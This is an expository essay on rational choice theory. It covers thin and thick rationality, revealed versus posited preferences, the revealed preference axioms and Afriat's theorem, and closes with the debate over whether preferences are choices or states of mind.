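# Thin and Thick Rationality: Inferring Preferences from Choices or Assuming Them in Advance

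## What thin and thick rationality mean

Rational choice theory is a family of models that economists, political scientists and philosophers use to explain behaviour. Each model treats people as choosing an available option that they rank at least as high as any other. The modeller can get this ranking in two ways. One is to infer a ranking that would account for people's choices; economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. The other is to assume a ranking before looking at the behaviour (parties want votes, firms want profit) and work out what someone with that ranking would do. A preference assumed this way is a posited preference.

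Writers often use "thin" and "thick" to describe this contrast. They also use the words for a different contrast, between assuming only that people's preferences are consistent and assuming in addition that people want some particular thing. The two contrasts often coincide, so they are easy to confuse.

### Rankings, menus and utility

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman illustrates preferences with a woman called Jill, who likes bread best, is indifferent between a banana and a pineapple, and likes an apple least. This ranking is her preference relation. For any two foods x and y, it specifies whether x is at least as good as y for her, which means only that she prefers x or is indifferent between them. It doesn't measure the foods' nutrition or merit.

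Economists usually put two conditions on a preference relation:

- Completeness: for any two options x and y, x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both. Jill can compare anything with anything.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Hausman illustrates this by having Jill write the foods on lined paper, with better ones higher up and foods she is indifferent between on the same line. Completeness means that every food has a place on the page, and transitivity means that no food needs two places. Suppose she preferred bread to bananas, bananas to apples, and apples to bread. Then bread would have to go both above and below apples, and she would have no best choice among the three, because she would like another food more than whichever she picked. A preference relation that meets both conditions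 is usually called consistent.

We can number the lines, giving higher numbers to higher lines. Bread might get 4, the banana and the pineapple 2 each, and the apple 1. These numbers form a utility function, which assigns a number $u$ to each option so that $u(x) \geq u(y)$ exactly when x is at least as good as y. The numbers 900, 7, 7 and −3 would do equally well, because only the order matters, so the first set doesn't imply that Jill likes bread "twice as much" as a banana. When economists write that she maximises utility, they mean that she ranks no available option above the one she takes, not that she is seeking utility as she might seek pleasure or nourishment.

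(Numbering lines works for any finite list. When options vary continuously there is a snag. Hausman's example is Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but they violate a further condition, continuity, that mathematicians use to prove that a continuous utility function exists.)

The options available on one occasion form a menu. The shop has run out of bread, so Jill's menu is the banana, the pineapple and the apple. She takes the banana, but could just as well have taken the pineapple. The description of each option has to include whatever matters to the person choosing, or the ranking will seem to change every few hours. Hausman has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" as such, but he has one at breakfast and a different one after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon.

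So far the theory only describes how people rank options. To make it a theory of behaviour, the modeller must also assume that people choose a top-ranked option from those they believe they have. Most writers now use "thin rationality" to mean consistent preferences plus this link to choice. It allows very strange preferences. Hausman imagines Peter, who would rather have a side serving of mouse droppings than one of carrots. Peter violates the theory only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

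### Rival uses of the two words

In *The Theory of Choice*, McCarty and Meirowitz (2007) define rationality for students of political game theory as, roughly, behaviour that fits complete and transitive preferences. They call this thin because the two conditions specify almost nothing about what people want. Rationality becomes thick when the analyst specifies concrete goals, and their examples are wealth, status and fame.

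An older use has a different opposite. Jon Elster, in *Rationality*, the opening chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, took the word "thin" from similar terminology in the political philosopher John Rawls. Elster's thin theory is also about consistency, but he spreads it more widely: a person's beliefs must not contradict one another, the desires must be consistent among themselves, and the action must fit both. What he sets against it is a "broad" theory, in which the beliefs and desires have to be rational themselves. For beliefs, that means resting on the available evidence. For desires he found the matter harder, and settled on autonomy. (The title of his book comes from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, a case of a desire that bends to fit what is possible.)

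Elster's broad theory of rationality differs from a thick account in the textbook sense. Suppose a sick man wants to recover, believes that a spell will cure him, and recites it. He is rational on the thin theory because his action fits his belief and desire, but not on the broad theory, because he has no evidence for the belief. Applying the broad theory means judging a person's reasons, which a thick account does not involve. An analyst who writes "politicians want votes" neither approves of wanting votes nor asks how the politicians came to want them. A politician who wants only votes and plans his campaign by horoscope fits the thick description but fails Elster's broad test.

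Elster placed the broad theory between mere consistency and a full account of the true and the good. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, takes the economist's theory of the consumer as the standard case of the thin theory, but he also shows that Elster's version is looser, because it allows for actions that satisfy a desire without being the best way to do so. Elster's version can therefore include the work of Herbert Simon, the political scientist and economist who modelled people as settling for an option that is good enough. Mongin adds that completeness does not seem to belong to rationality at all and has nothing to do with consistency, because someone who cannot compare two options has not contradicted herself.

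He also shows that a best choice can exist without transitivity. Suppose Jill prefers bread to bananas and bananas to apples, but is indifferent between bread and apples. Her preferences are not transitive, yet every menu made from the three contains something she ranks at least as high as everything else on it. Consistency, transitivity and the ability to choose the best are therefore separate properties, although economists normally assume them together.

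Political scientists usually cite John Ferejohn for this distinction. Green and Shapiro (1994), in *La política explicada por la teoría de la elección racional*, a Spanish-language article drawn from their critique of the field, report his definitions from a 1991 essay. In a thin account, the analyst assumes only that people use the means they have efficiently in pursuit of their ends. In a thick account, the analyst also makes assumptions about people's preferences and beliefs. On this definition, a model could be thick because of what its author assumes voters know, even if it assumes nothing about what they want, whereas McCarty and Meirowitz's definition depends only on goals.

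Ferejohn (1991), in *Rationality and Interpretation*, used parliamentary elections in early Stuart England to argue that rational explanations and interpretive ones (roughly, those that work from what an action meant to the people involved) need each other, because either kind alone can at best rule out some patterns of action as inconsistent and cannot single out what people actually did.

Green and Shapiro use Ferejohn's distinction to classify much of social science. Neoclassical economics is thin about consumers, assuming that they maximise utility without specifying what they value, and thick about firms, assuming that they maximise profit. Hobbes, who assumed that people seek power, and Bentham, who assumed that they seek pleasure, both gave thick accounts. Most rational choice work on politics is also thick. It assumes that parties seek votes, legislators and bureaucrats seek to advance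 their careers, and interest groups seek anything from profit to the preservation of the environment. The main thin exception is research on voting cycles, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

But Green and Shapiro also warn that the difference between thin and thick rationality is a matter of degree. An analyst who claims to assume nothing about goals will often assume that tastes stay the same over time, or that other people's behaviour does not directly affect them. Either assumption is stronger than anything thin rationality includes. They doubt that applied work is often close to purely thin.

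All these definitions concern how much the analyst assumes. The one from William Riker, a leading advocate of rational choice in political science, also specifies where the preferences come from. The only source used here for his terms is Wikisum's *Riker*, a set of anonymous student notes on his essay "Political Science and Rational Choice", and the notes' host does not vouch for their accuracy. According to the notes, he distinguished procedural rationality, or "revealed preference", which assumes nothing about goals, from substantive rationality, or "posited preference", which assumes particular goals or an ordering of them. Procedural rationality was attractive because it let a researcher reason backwards from choices to people's tastes and to the institutions they were choosing in.

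Riker's use of "procedural" and "substantive" is unfortunate, because Simon had already given these words other meanings. In *Human Nature in Politics*, Simon used "procedural rationality" for the bounded rationality that cognitive psychologists study, and "substantive rationality" for the global rationality of economics. A standard economic model of the consumer is therefore procedural in Riker's vocabulary and substantive in Simon's.

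Another political scientist, Paul MacDonald, writes of "thin-subjectivist" and "thick-objectivist" preferences. These labels link how much content the preferences have to the standpoint from which someone describes them.

### Content and source

Riker's pairing merges two independent questions. The first, about content, is how much the modeller specifies about what people want. The second, about source, is whether the modeller infers preferences from behaviour or assumes them in advance. Each question has two answers, which makes four combinations, and social scientists use all of them.

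| | Inferred from choices | Set down in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No goal stated** | Consumer demand analysis | Arrow's theorem |
| **Goal stated** | A fixed formula with estimated weights | Vote-seeking parties |

Riker's term "revealed preference" fits consumer demand analysis, in which an economist has a record of prices and purchases and asks whether some ranking of the goods would account for it. If Jill buys a banana for 50p when she could have bought an apple for 40p, the economist infers that she likes the banana at least as much as the apple. If she has 50p the following week, bananas have gone up to 70p, and she buys the apple, the economist learns nothing new about how she ranks the two, because she couldn't afford the banana. The revealed preference axioms are conditions that a whole record of such purchases must meet if a ranking is to account for it. None of this requires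 the economist to know why Jill likes bananas.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, also involves no goals, but Arrow started with people's preferences instead of inferring them. He asked for a rule that would turn any combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. Two of his conditions look mild. The group must prefer x to y if everyone does, and its ranking of x and y must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite number of people, the only rules that satisfy all these requirements make one person a dictator, whose every strict preference becomes the group's.

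The difficulty is visible in a household of three that votes on what to buy:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jill | bread | banana | apple |
| Second person | banana | apple | bread |
| Third person | apple | bread | banana |

Three people vote two to one for bread over the banana, the banana over the apple, and the apple over bread. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. Arrow needed no observations for his proof because he let people have any consistent rankings. "Posited" is a slightly strained word here, since he posited no particular ranking, only the range of rankings the rule must handle.

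Most people who talk of thick rationality have vote-seeking parties in mind. The modeller assumes that a party ranks platforms by the votes they would bring, so that it prefers a platform that would win 52 per cent of the vote to one that would win 48, and then works out which platform the party would adopt. The modeller can assume this without studying the party's past platforms, but should check the assumption against them afterwards.

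The remaining combination is very common in applied economics, and the thin/thick vocabulary has no good name for it. Suppose that an economist wants to know how much people care about others' incomes. She posits a formula in which a person's utility is her own money plus some weight $a$ times the other person's money:

$$u = \text{own} + a \times \text{other}$$

The economist then offers Jill two choices. In the first, Jill can have £6 for herself and nothing for the other person, or £5 for herself and £3 for the other. She takes the second option, so $5 + 3a \geq 6$, and $a$ is at least 1/3. In the second, she can have £6 and nothing for the other person, or £4 each. She takes the £6, so $6 \geq 4 + 4a$, and $a$ is at most 1/2. The economist has inferred a range for $a$ from Jill's choices, but she assumed in advance that Jill cares only about the two amounts of money and trades one for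 the other at a constant rate. The formula has no term for a dislike of unequal splits, so if Jill has one, it will affect the estimate of $a$ without anyone noticing.

Preferences can therefore be both inferred and posited, just as a model can be more or less thick. Consistency is common to all four cases. In *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, a hostile review of Green and Shapiro's book, James Johnson (1996) describes the whole research tradition as committed only to the thin concept, to which particular theories add their own substantive interpretations.

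In that book Green and Shapiro presented thick models, such as Mancur Olson's work on why groups fail to act in their common interest, as what theorists fall back on because results like Arrow's are rare. Johnson replied that Olson needed a thick model because he wanted to explain behaviour, which requires a statement of goals, whereas Arrow was examining whether a set of ideals could be satisfied together. On Johnson's reading, Arrow and Olson do not disagree about rationality. Thin and thick modellers still disagree about the content and source of preferences.

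Consistency plays a different role in the two methods, though. Someone who infers preferences needs the choices to be consistent, because otherwise no ranking fits them, and recorded choices may well be inconsistent. Assuming a single measurable goal guarantees consistency. Any two vote totals can be compared, and if one total is at least as large as a second, and the second at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third. A party that ranks platforms by votes therefore has complete and transitive preferences, whether or not its leaders have thought about the matter. If the party also has a second goal, such as loyalty to its principles, this is no longer guaranteed. The modeller then has to decide how many votes the party would give up for how much principle, or accept that the party cannot compare some platforms.

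## How preferences are recovered from choices

To infer preferences, an economist has to find out whether any consistent ranking fits the recorded choices and, if one does, how much the choices reveal about it. Most of the tools for this come from consumer demand theory and go back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson.

By then many economists had stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction. They worked with indifference curves, which join the bundles (combinations of goods) that a consumer likes equally well. They also assumed that these curves bend so that the more bananas Jill has relative to bread, the less bread she would give up for another banana. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this. Economists had given up introspection as evidence about utility, so they could not consistently use it as evidence about indifference. As far as he could see, they believed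 it because it led to plausible demand curves, which makes the argument circular. He complained that modern theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept" and proposed to start from purchases instead.

(It is easy to make him sound more radical than he was. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson favoured ordinal utility, meaning numbers that convey only a ranking, and that he never set out to rid economics of utility altogether.)

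### The weak axiom

Suppose Jill has £10 to spend on two goods, where (4, 2) means four units of the first and two of the second. The first good costs £2 a unit and the second £1. She buys (4, 2) for £10, though she could have bought (2, 4) for £8. Later the prices are swapped, and she buys (2, 4) for £10, though she could have bought (4, 2) for £8.

Each time she turns down a cheaper bundle that she chooses, at greater expense, on the other occasion. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules this out. If a person buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, then whenever she buys the other, she cannot afford the first. In symbols, let $p_t$ be the prices on occasion $t$, $x_t$ the bundle she buys then, and $p_t \cdot x_s$ what the bundle from occasion $s$ would cost at the prices of occasion $t$. For any two different bundles $x_t$ and $x_s$,

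$$p_t \cdot x_t \geq p_t \cdot x_s \quad \text{implies} \quad p_s \cdot x_s < p_s \cdot x_t.$$

For Jill's two purchases, the left side is 10 ≥ 8, which is true, and the right side is 10 < 8, which is false.

This condition does not refer to utility, but it treats whatever Jill buys as strictly better than everything else she could have bought. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, points out that this works only because Samuelson confined himself to consumers who buy at given market prices. If Jill is indifferent between a banana and a pineapple, she can consistently take the banana on Monday and the pineapple on Tuesday, but a rule that treats every choice as a strict preference would classify her choices as inconsistent.

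Samuelson showed that the weak axiom yields all but one of the restrictions on demand that economists had derived from utility maximisation. The exception concerns how the price of one good affects demand for another. Suppose the price of bread rises slightly, and Jill gets enough extra money to make up for it. Her demand for bananas will change by some amount. If she maximises utility, an equal rise in the price of bananas, again with compensation, must change her demand for bread by the same amount. The weak axiom doesn't guarantee this, and by 1950 Samuelson acknowledged that it was not enough by itself.

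### Longer cycles

The weak axiom compares purchases only in pairs, but with three goods a person can be inconsistent without any pair of purchases conflicting. Suppose Jill has £4 to spend on each of three occasions, and each time she buys a kilo each of two foods. The table gives the price per kilo of bread, bananas and apples, and what each pair of foods would cost.

| Prices (bread, bananas, apples) | Bread and apples | Bread and bananas | Bananas and apples | Jill buys |
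| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1, £2, £3 | £4 | £3 | £5 | bread and apples |
| £3, £1, £2 | £5 | £4 | £3 | bread and bananas |
| £2, £3, £1 | £3 | £5 | £4 | bananas and apples |

A shopper buys bread and apples when she could have afforded bread and bananas, bread and bananas when she could have afforded bananas and apples, and bananas and apples when she could have afforded bread and apples. No two of these purchases violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because each time the third combination is too expensive. But her choices form a cycle, so no consistent ranking can explain them if she strictly prefers what she buys to the alternatives she could afford.

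Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the strong axiom. Write $x_t \, S \, x_s$ when $x_s$ is a different bundle that Jill could have afforded on occasion $t$. The strong axiom is the condition that no chain of purchases, however long, has the form

$$x_1 \, S \, x_2 \, S \dots S \, x_K \, S \, x_1.$$

The weak axiom is the case of a chain with only two purchases in it.

The strong axiom still leaves no room for ties. Suppose that prices stay at £2 and £1 for two weeks, and Jill buys (4, 2) in one week and (3, 4) in the next. Both cost £10, so she could have had either bundle both times, and she violates the strong axiom. The obvious explanation is that she likes them equally well. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, accommodates this by distinguishing between two relations. Write $x_t \, R \, x_s$ if $x_s$ would have cost no more than $x_t$ on occasion $t$, and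 $x_t \, P \, x_s$ if it would have cost strictly less. GARP is the condition that there is no chain with

$$x_1 \, R \, x_2 \, R \dots R \, x_K \quad \text{and} \quad x_K \, P \, x_1.$$

If $x_1$ cost less than the bundle Jill bought, she could have bought $x_1$ and spent the difference on a little more of everything. Assuming that she likes having more, she must strictly prefer the bundle she bought to $x_1$. Buying (4, 2) and (3, 4) at the same prices passes the test because they cost the same, while the circle in the table fails. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in their survey, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, that with only two goods it is enough to check pairs of purchases. With three or more goods, longer chains matter too.

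### Choices from finite menus

Many choices don't involve prices, such as a voter's choice among candidates or a graduate's choice among three job offers. In such cases, $C(S)$ denotes the set of options a person would be willing to take from the menu $S$. It contains more than one option if she is indifferent between the best ones. The economist Amartya Sen stated two conditions on these sets, which he called alpha and beta.

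Alpha is the condition that if $S$ is part of a larger menu $T$, and an option $x$ in $S$ belongs to $C(T)$, then $x$ belongs to $C(S)$. Under alpha, if Jill would take a banana from a bowl of bananas, pineapples and apples, she would still take one if the bowl held only bananas and pineapples.

Beta applies when the menu is enlarged. If $x$ and $y$ both belong to $C(S)$, and $S$ is a subset of $T$, then $C(T)$ contains both of them or neither. Suppose Jill would take either a banana or a pineapple when those are the only options. If bread is added, she may no longer want either fruit, but she can't still be willing to take the banana while rejecting the pineapple without violating beta.

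If we know what she would take from every finite menu, and she would always take something, then alpha and beta hold exactly when there is one complete and transitive ranking such that $C(S)$ consists of the top-ranked options in $S$, for every menu $S$. Such a ranking implies both conditions. To prove the converse, we build the ranking from menus of two, counting $x$ as at least as good as $y$ if she would take $x$ from a menu of $x$ and $y$. This ranking is complete because she would take something from every such menu.

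To see that her preferences are transitive, suppose that Jill would take bread when the alternative is a banana, and a banana when the alternative is an apple. If she would take the apple when offered all three, then by alpha she would also take it from the menu of banana and apple. She would take the banana from that menu too, so by beta she would take the banana from all three. By the same reasoning, if she would take the banana from all three, she would also take the bread. So she would take bread from the three in every case, and by alpha she would take it when the alternative is an apple. The same two steps show that she would take exactly the options this ranking puts at the top of any menu.

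Alpha and beta do not guarantee a ranking unless we know her choices from every menu. Suppose an observer has seen Jill choose only from menus of two, and she took bread over a banana, a banana over an apple, and an apple over bread. Alpha and beta only compare a menu with a larger menu that contains it, and no menu of two contains another. So the record satisfies both conditions, although no ranking with strict preferences fits it. For incomplete records we need a condition about chains, like GARP. Marcel Richter found one in 1966 and called it the congruence axiom. Let $x \, R \, y$ mean that the person would take $x$ from some menu containing $y$, and $x \, P \, y$ that she would take $x$ but not $y$ from some menu containing both. As Dziewulski and colleagues explain, a ranking fits her choices if and only if no chain of $R$s ends in a $P$ back to its start, whichever menus the observer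 has seen. Wakker (1989) names Richter's theorem and an earlier one by Arrow, from 1959, as the main results on when a ranking lies behind choices from menus.

### Afriat's theorem

An economist can explain any record of purchases by supposing that the consumer is indifferent between all bundles. To make the theory testable, the economist has to rule this out, usually by assuming local non-satiation. This means that for any bundle, there is another very close to it that the consumer would prefer.

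Samuelson and Houthakker had also supposed that the economist knows what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. An actual record contains a limited number of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that for any such record the following four statements are equivalent, so that if one of them is true, all of them are:

- Some locally non-satiated ranking explains the purchases, in the sense that each bundle is at least as good as anything else the consumer could have afforded at the time.
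- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers $U_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$, one of each for every purchase, such that for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$

$$U_s \leq U_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

- A utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave explains the purchases. (Concave means, roughly, that extra quantities never become more valuable as she gets more.)

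We can think of $U_t$ as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion $t$, and of $\lambda_t$ as the utility of one more pound then. Buying $x_s$ instead would have cost $p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$ more. So if (8, 1) would have cost £7 more than the bundle Jill bought, its utility can be higher by at most $7\lambda_t$. The difference may be smaller, because each extra pound is worth less to her as she gets more.

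The inequalities detect a violation in Jill's first two purchases, (4, 2) and then (2, 4). Each time, the other bundle would have cost £2 less, so the inequalities require $U_2 \leq U_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $U_1 \leq U_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding these two gives $0 \leq -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

Now suppose that at the same two sets of prices she had bought (1, 8) and then (8, 1). Each bundle cost £10 when she bought it, and the other would have cost £17. She could not have afforded the other bundle either time, so her choices do not conflict. Setting both $U$s to 10 and both $\lambda$s to 1 satisfies Afriat's inequalities, since each becomes 10 ≤ 10 + 7.

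These numbers also produce a utility function. Each purchase puts a ceiling on the utility of any other bundle $x$, namely $U_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)$, and we give $x$ the lowest of its ceilings. If $x$ cost no more than $x_t$ at the time, then its ceiling from that purchase is at most $U_t$, so $x$ can't beat the bundle she bought. With a units of the first good and b of the second, Jill's two ceilings are 10 + (2a + b − 10) and 10 + (a + 2b − 10), so her utility function is

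$$u = \min(2a + b, \; a + 2b).$$

The theorem shows that if any non-satiated ranking fits a record of purchases, a continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits it too. Economists therefore can't use purchases at fixed prices to test the assumption about indifference curves that Samuelson found circular. They can make the assumption without fitting the purchases any worse, but a record that passes GARP isn't evidence for it.

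### Testing a record, and measuring a failure

*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces how Afriat's theorem became a practical test. Afriat's presentation was hard to follow, but Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian in 1982 gave clearer versions with complete proofs. Varian also coined the name GARP for the condition Afriat had called cyclical consistency, and supplied a fast algorithm for checking it. The algorithm makes a square table with a row and a column for every purchase, and marks a cell when the buyer could have afforded the column's bundle at the time of the row's purchase. It then fills in the indirect links, so that if A leads to B and B leads to C, it marks A as leading to C. Finally, it looks for any marked cell where the buyer, at the time of the column's purchase, could have bought the row's bundle for strictly less than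 she spent. If there is none, the purchases satisfy GARP.

That gives only a yes or a no. A person who wastes a few pence once in a hundred shopping trips fails just as surely as one who buys at random. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian (1990) described ways of measuring how badly a record fails, and found that 38 consumers came very close to optimising. The most popular measure is one that Afriat had devised in the early 1970s, the critical cost efficiency index. Choose a number $e$ between 0 and 1 and pretend that the consumer had only the fraction $e$ of her money, so that a bundle counts as one she turned down only if

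$$e \, p_t \cdot x_t \geq p_t \cdot x_s.$$

Lowering $e$ removes comparisons, which makes GARP easier to satisfy. The index is the highest $e$ at which the record passes, so it is 1 for a record that satisfies GARP.

For Jill's purchases of (4, 2) and (2, 4), the index is 0.8. At $e = 0.9$, we pretend that she had £9 each time. The bundle she turned down cost £8, which is still less, so the contradiction remains. At $e = 0.8$, we pretend that she had £8 each time. The other bundle cost exactly that, so we can treat the two bundles as tied.

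Economists usually interpret the shortfall as waste. The utility function $u = \min(2a + b, a + 2b)$ gives (4, 2) and (2, 4) the same score, 8. On that ranking, Jill wasted a fifth of her money by paying £10 for (4, 2) when she could have bought (2, 4) for £8. Reducing every budget by the same fraction is rather crude, and Varian proposed letting the fraction differ from one purchase to the next. In this example, reducing one of the two budgets to just under 80 per cent and leaving the other alone is enough.

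If Jill had no preferences and chose at random along her two budget lines, she would still pass GARP eight times in nine, because she would violate it only when both bundles fell on the third of the line that lies inside the other budget. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that passing becomes even more likely as goods are added. In their illustration with two goods and two budgets, 40/49 of all possible pairs of choices pass, or about 82 per cent, and a third good raises this to about 95 per cent. They prove that if the number of purchases stays fixed and prices keep varying enough across goods, the proportion approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. This happens because a violation requires the buyer to concentrate her spending on the particular goods that were cheap on another occasion, and with hundreds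 of goods, hardly any of the possible ways of spending money are that lopsided. A supermarket's records may therefore pass simply because they cover so many products.

### How much a passing record leaves open

Jill's purchases of (1, 8) and (8, 1) pass, and $u = \min(2a + b, a + 2b)$ explains them. So does

$$v = a^{2/3} + b^{2/3}.$$

A person with utility function $v$ spends her money so that the cube root of b/a equals the price of the first good divided by the price of the second. At prices of £2 and £1 the ratio is 2, so she buys eight times as much of the second good as of the first. With £10, she buys (1, 8). If the prices are swapped, she buys (8, 1).

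The two functions are not different ways of numbering the same ranking. Compare 3.4 units of each good with ten units of the second good alone:

| | (3.4, 3.4) | (0, 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $u = \min(2a + b, a + 2b)$ | 10.2 | 10 |
| $v = a^{2/3} + b^{2/3}$ | about 4.52 | about 4.64 |

Someone with preferences $u$ would rather have the balanced bundle, and someone with preferences $v$ would rather have the ten units. Jill's purchases fit both rankings and infinitely many others. Afriat's procedure returns $u$ because of how it builds the function, so the result is not evidence that Jill has preferences $u$ rather than one of the others.

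The two rankings also predict different purchases. At prices of £3 and £2, with £10 to spend, $u$ leads to (2, 2) and $v$ to roughly (1.03, 3.46). GARP alone gives no prediction here, because Jill can't afford either of her earlier bundles on the new budget, so nothing she buys now can complete a cycle. GARP starts to restrict her choice at £19, when she can just afford (1, 8). If she then bought less than one unit of the first good, she would be choosing a bundle that she turned down when she bought (1, 8), although it was strictly cheaper at the time. GARP therefore requires her to buy at least one unit of the first good, of which she could afford at most six and a third.

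Critics have long complained that revealed preference conditions give imprecise predictions when people pass them, and don't help to show how tastes have changed when people fail. Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing Is Revealed Preference?*, answered that newer methods had overcome both problems and could put tight bounds on how demand responds to prices. Economists using the method he and his colleagues developed first estimate how spending on each good varies with income, then compare purchases at incomes where the budgets overlap, much as raising Jill's budget from £10 to £19 made a weak prediction possible where there had been none. This tightens the bounds, but they then depend on the estimates as well as the choices, and two recorded purchases by one person give little data to estimate from.

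### What the method takes for granted

The tests assume that the consumer's ranking stays the same over the whole period in which purchases are recorded. If Jill bought (4, 2) in March and (2, 4) in October, she may have had consistent preferences on both dates but changed her mind in between. The tests also assume that the purchases reflect a single ranking. If Jill shopped in March and her partner shopped in October, their combined record could fail the tests even though each of them chose consistently. Household records often do fail, and one response is to model the couple as two people with their own preferences who bargain over a shared budget.

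The economist also needs to know what was on the menu. Prices and total spending don't determine this for a shopper who divides her money into separate pots. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting*, work out what purchases look like when people keep such accounts and won't move money between them. On her first trip Jill spent £8 on the first good and £2 on the second. If she had set aside £2 for the second good, then (2, 4) was not available to her, because its four units of the second good would have cost £4. On her second trip the goods' roles were reversed, and (4, 2) was unavailable for the same reason, so her violation disappears. Blow and Crawford show that with a single account the model reduces to GARP, and that with as many accounts as goods it can explain any purchases. Between these extremes it is testable, provided that each good stays in the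 same account. The menu also has to consist of the options the person believed she had, which may differ from what was on the shelf.

Goods that come only in whole units cause a further problem. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a consumer who buys one unit of the first good when the prices are 3 and 2, and one unit of the second when they are 2 and 3. Both times she buys the more expensive good, which violates GARP. Yet if she has just enough money for that one unit and doesn't care which good she gets, she has done as well as she could, because the change from buying the cheaper good would not buy her anything else. GARP applies again if she also buys something divisible, such as petrol, because she could have spent the change on that.

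Finally, the economist has to describe the options as the consumer sees them, as with Hausman's coffee and beer. Suppose the first good is ice cream, and Jill bought four tubs in July at the high price and two in January at the low one. She looks inconsistent unless we treat ice cream in July and ice cream in January as different goods. But if we do this for every date, then nothing she bought on one date was for sale on any other, and no record could fail the test. A similar problem arises when the other items on a menu change what it means to take one of them. Before testing, the economist has to decide which differences between options matter to Jill, which is already an assumption about her preferences.

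## Whether a preference is a pattern of choice or a state of mind

Infinitely many rankings fit Jill's purchases of (1, 8) and (8, 1). Before we can ask which one is really hers, we need to know what a preference is.

On the behavioural interpretation, a statement about Jill's preferences summarises her choices. If only the choices she has actually made counted, she would have no preference between bread and quinces unless some shop had offered her both. So defenders usually include the choices she would make. Jill then weakly prefers bread to quinces if she would choose bread from some menu containing both. This is the relation $R$ from Richter's congruence axiom, extended to menus from which nobody has seen her choose.

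On the mentalist interpretation, a person's preference is a state of mind, such as wanting bread more than another food or judging it better. The preference combines with her beliefs to cause her choice, and the choice is evidence of the preference, as a rash is evidence of measles.

The two interpretations give the same ranking for a perfectly consistent chooser. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that if a person chooses consistently from every menu, exactly one ranking fits those choices, so one might leave it to metaphysicians whether that ranking is also a state of mind. The interpretations can differ when a shopper picks up the wrong tin by mistake, or chooses consistently without ever having compared the options.

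(Behavioural economics is something else again. It is the branch of economics that borrows from psychology, and many of its practitioners are mentalists.)

### Explaining a choice by a preference

Why did Franz walk to Starbucks for a cappuccino instead of staying in his office? Dietrich and List give the everyday answer: he preferred to drink coffee, and he believed that there was coffee at Starbucks and none in the office. Most philosophers who write about economic models think the models should provide explanations of this kind, and they conclude that preferences must be states of mind. Their argument runs as follows:

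- A model of choice should explain choices by citing what caused them and what reasons the person had.
- On the behavioural interpretation, "Jill prefers bread to bananas" means only that she takes, or would take, the bread when she could have either.
- The fact that she takes the bread is neither the cause of her taking it nor her reason for doing so.
- So preferences that explain choices must be something other than choices, and states of mind are the obvious candidates.

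In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman adds that economics would become trivial if economists could not say why an agent prefers one action to another. They would explain every action A by saying that the agent preferred A to the alternatives. They could not predict, for example, how investors' preferences for a company's shares would change when it settled a lawsuit. Economists avoid this problem by deriving preferences among actions from beliefs about the actions' consequences and preferences among those consequences.

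People have preferences about many consequences that nobody gets to choose. In Hausman's example, Marty may have preferred that Hillary Clinton win the presidency in 2008, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, but he could not choose either outcome. A defender of the behavioural interpretation can say that Marty would choose no hurricane if it were up to him. Hausman replies that this is a prediction about how Marty would act if he believed something he doesn't believe now, and that such a disposition is already a mentalist preference.

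### Hausman's total evaluations

Hausman himself argued in a 2012 book that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations in the sense that they rank options and influence choice. They are comparative because a preference, unlike a wish, always sets one option against another. They are subjective because a person ranks the options as she understands them. They are total because they reflect everything that influences her choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

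Hausman departs from ordinary speech in calling preferences "total" evaluations. Suppose Jill would enjoy an evening at home but visits her uncle because he is lonely. Most of us would say that she preferred to stay in and went out of duty. On Hausman's account, she preferred to go. He reaches this view by asking what preferences would have to be for economists' assumptions to be true of them. Economists assume that preferences, given beliefs and constraints, determine choices. If Jill's sense of duty moved her but was not part of her preferences, her preferences would not have determined what she did.

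A complete ranking of this kind would be, in Hausman's words, a "remarkable intellectual achievement". The philosopher Erik Angner has objected that the account requires people to do far too much thinking. Hausman answers that a ranking can be total, as opposed to partial, without being carefully thought out, so Jill's may rest on a whim. He also regards completeness and transitivity as idealisations, which are tolerable for a choice among a few cars but absurd for all the options in a life. I think this answers Angner's objection to the word "total". It leaves open whether people form such rankings at all when making ordinary choices.

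### Explaining without states of mind

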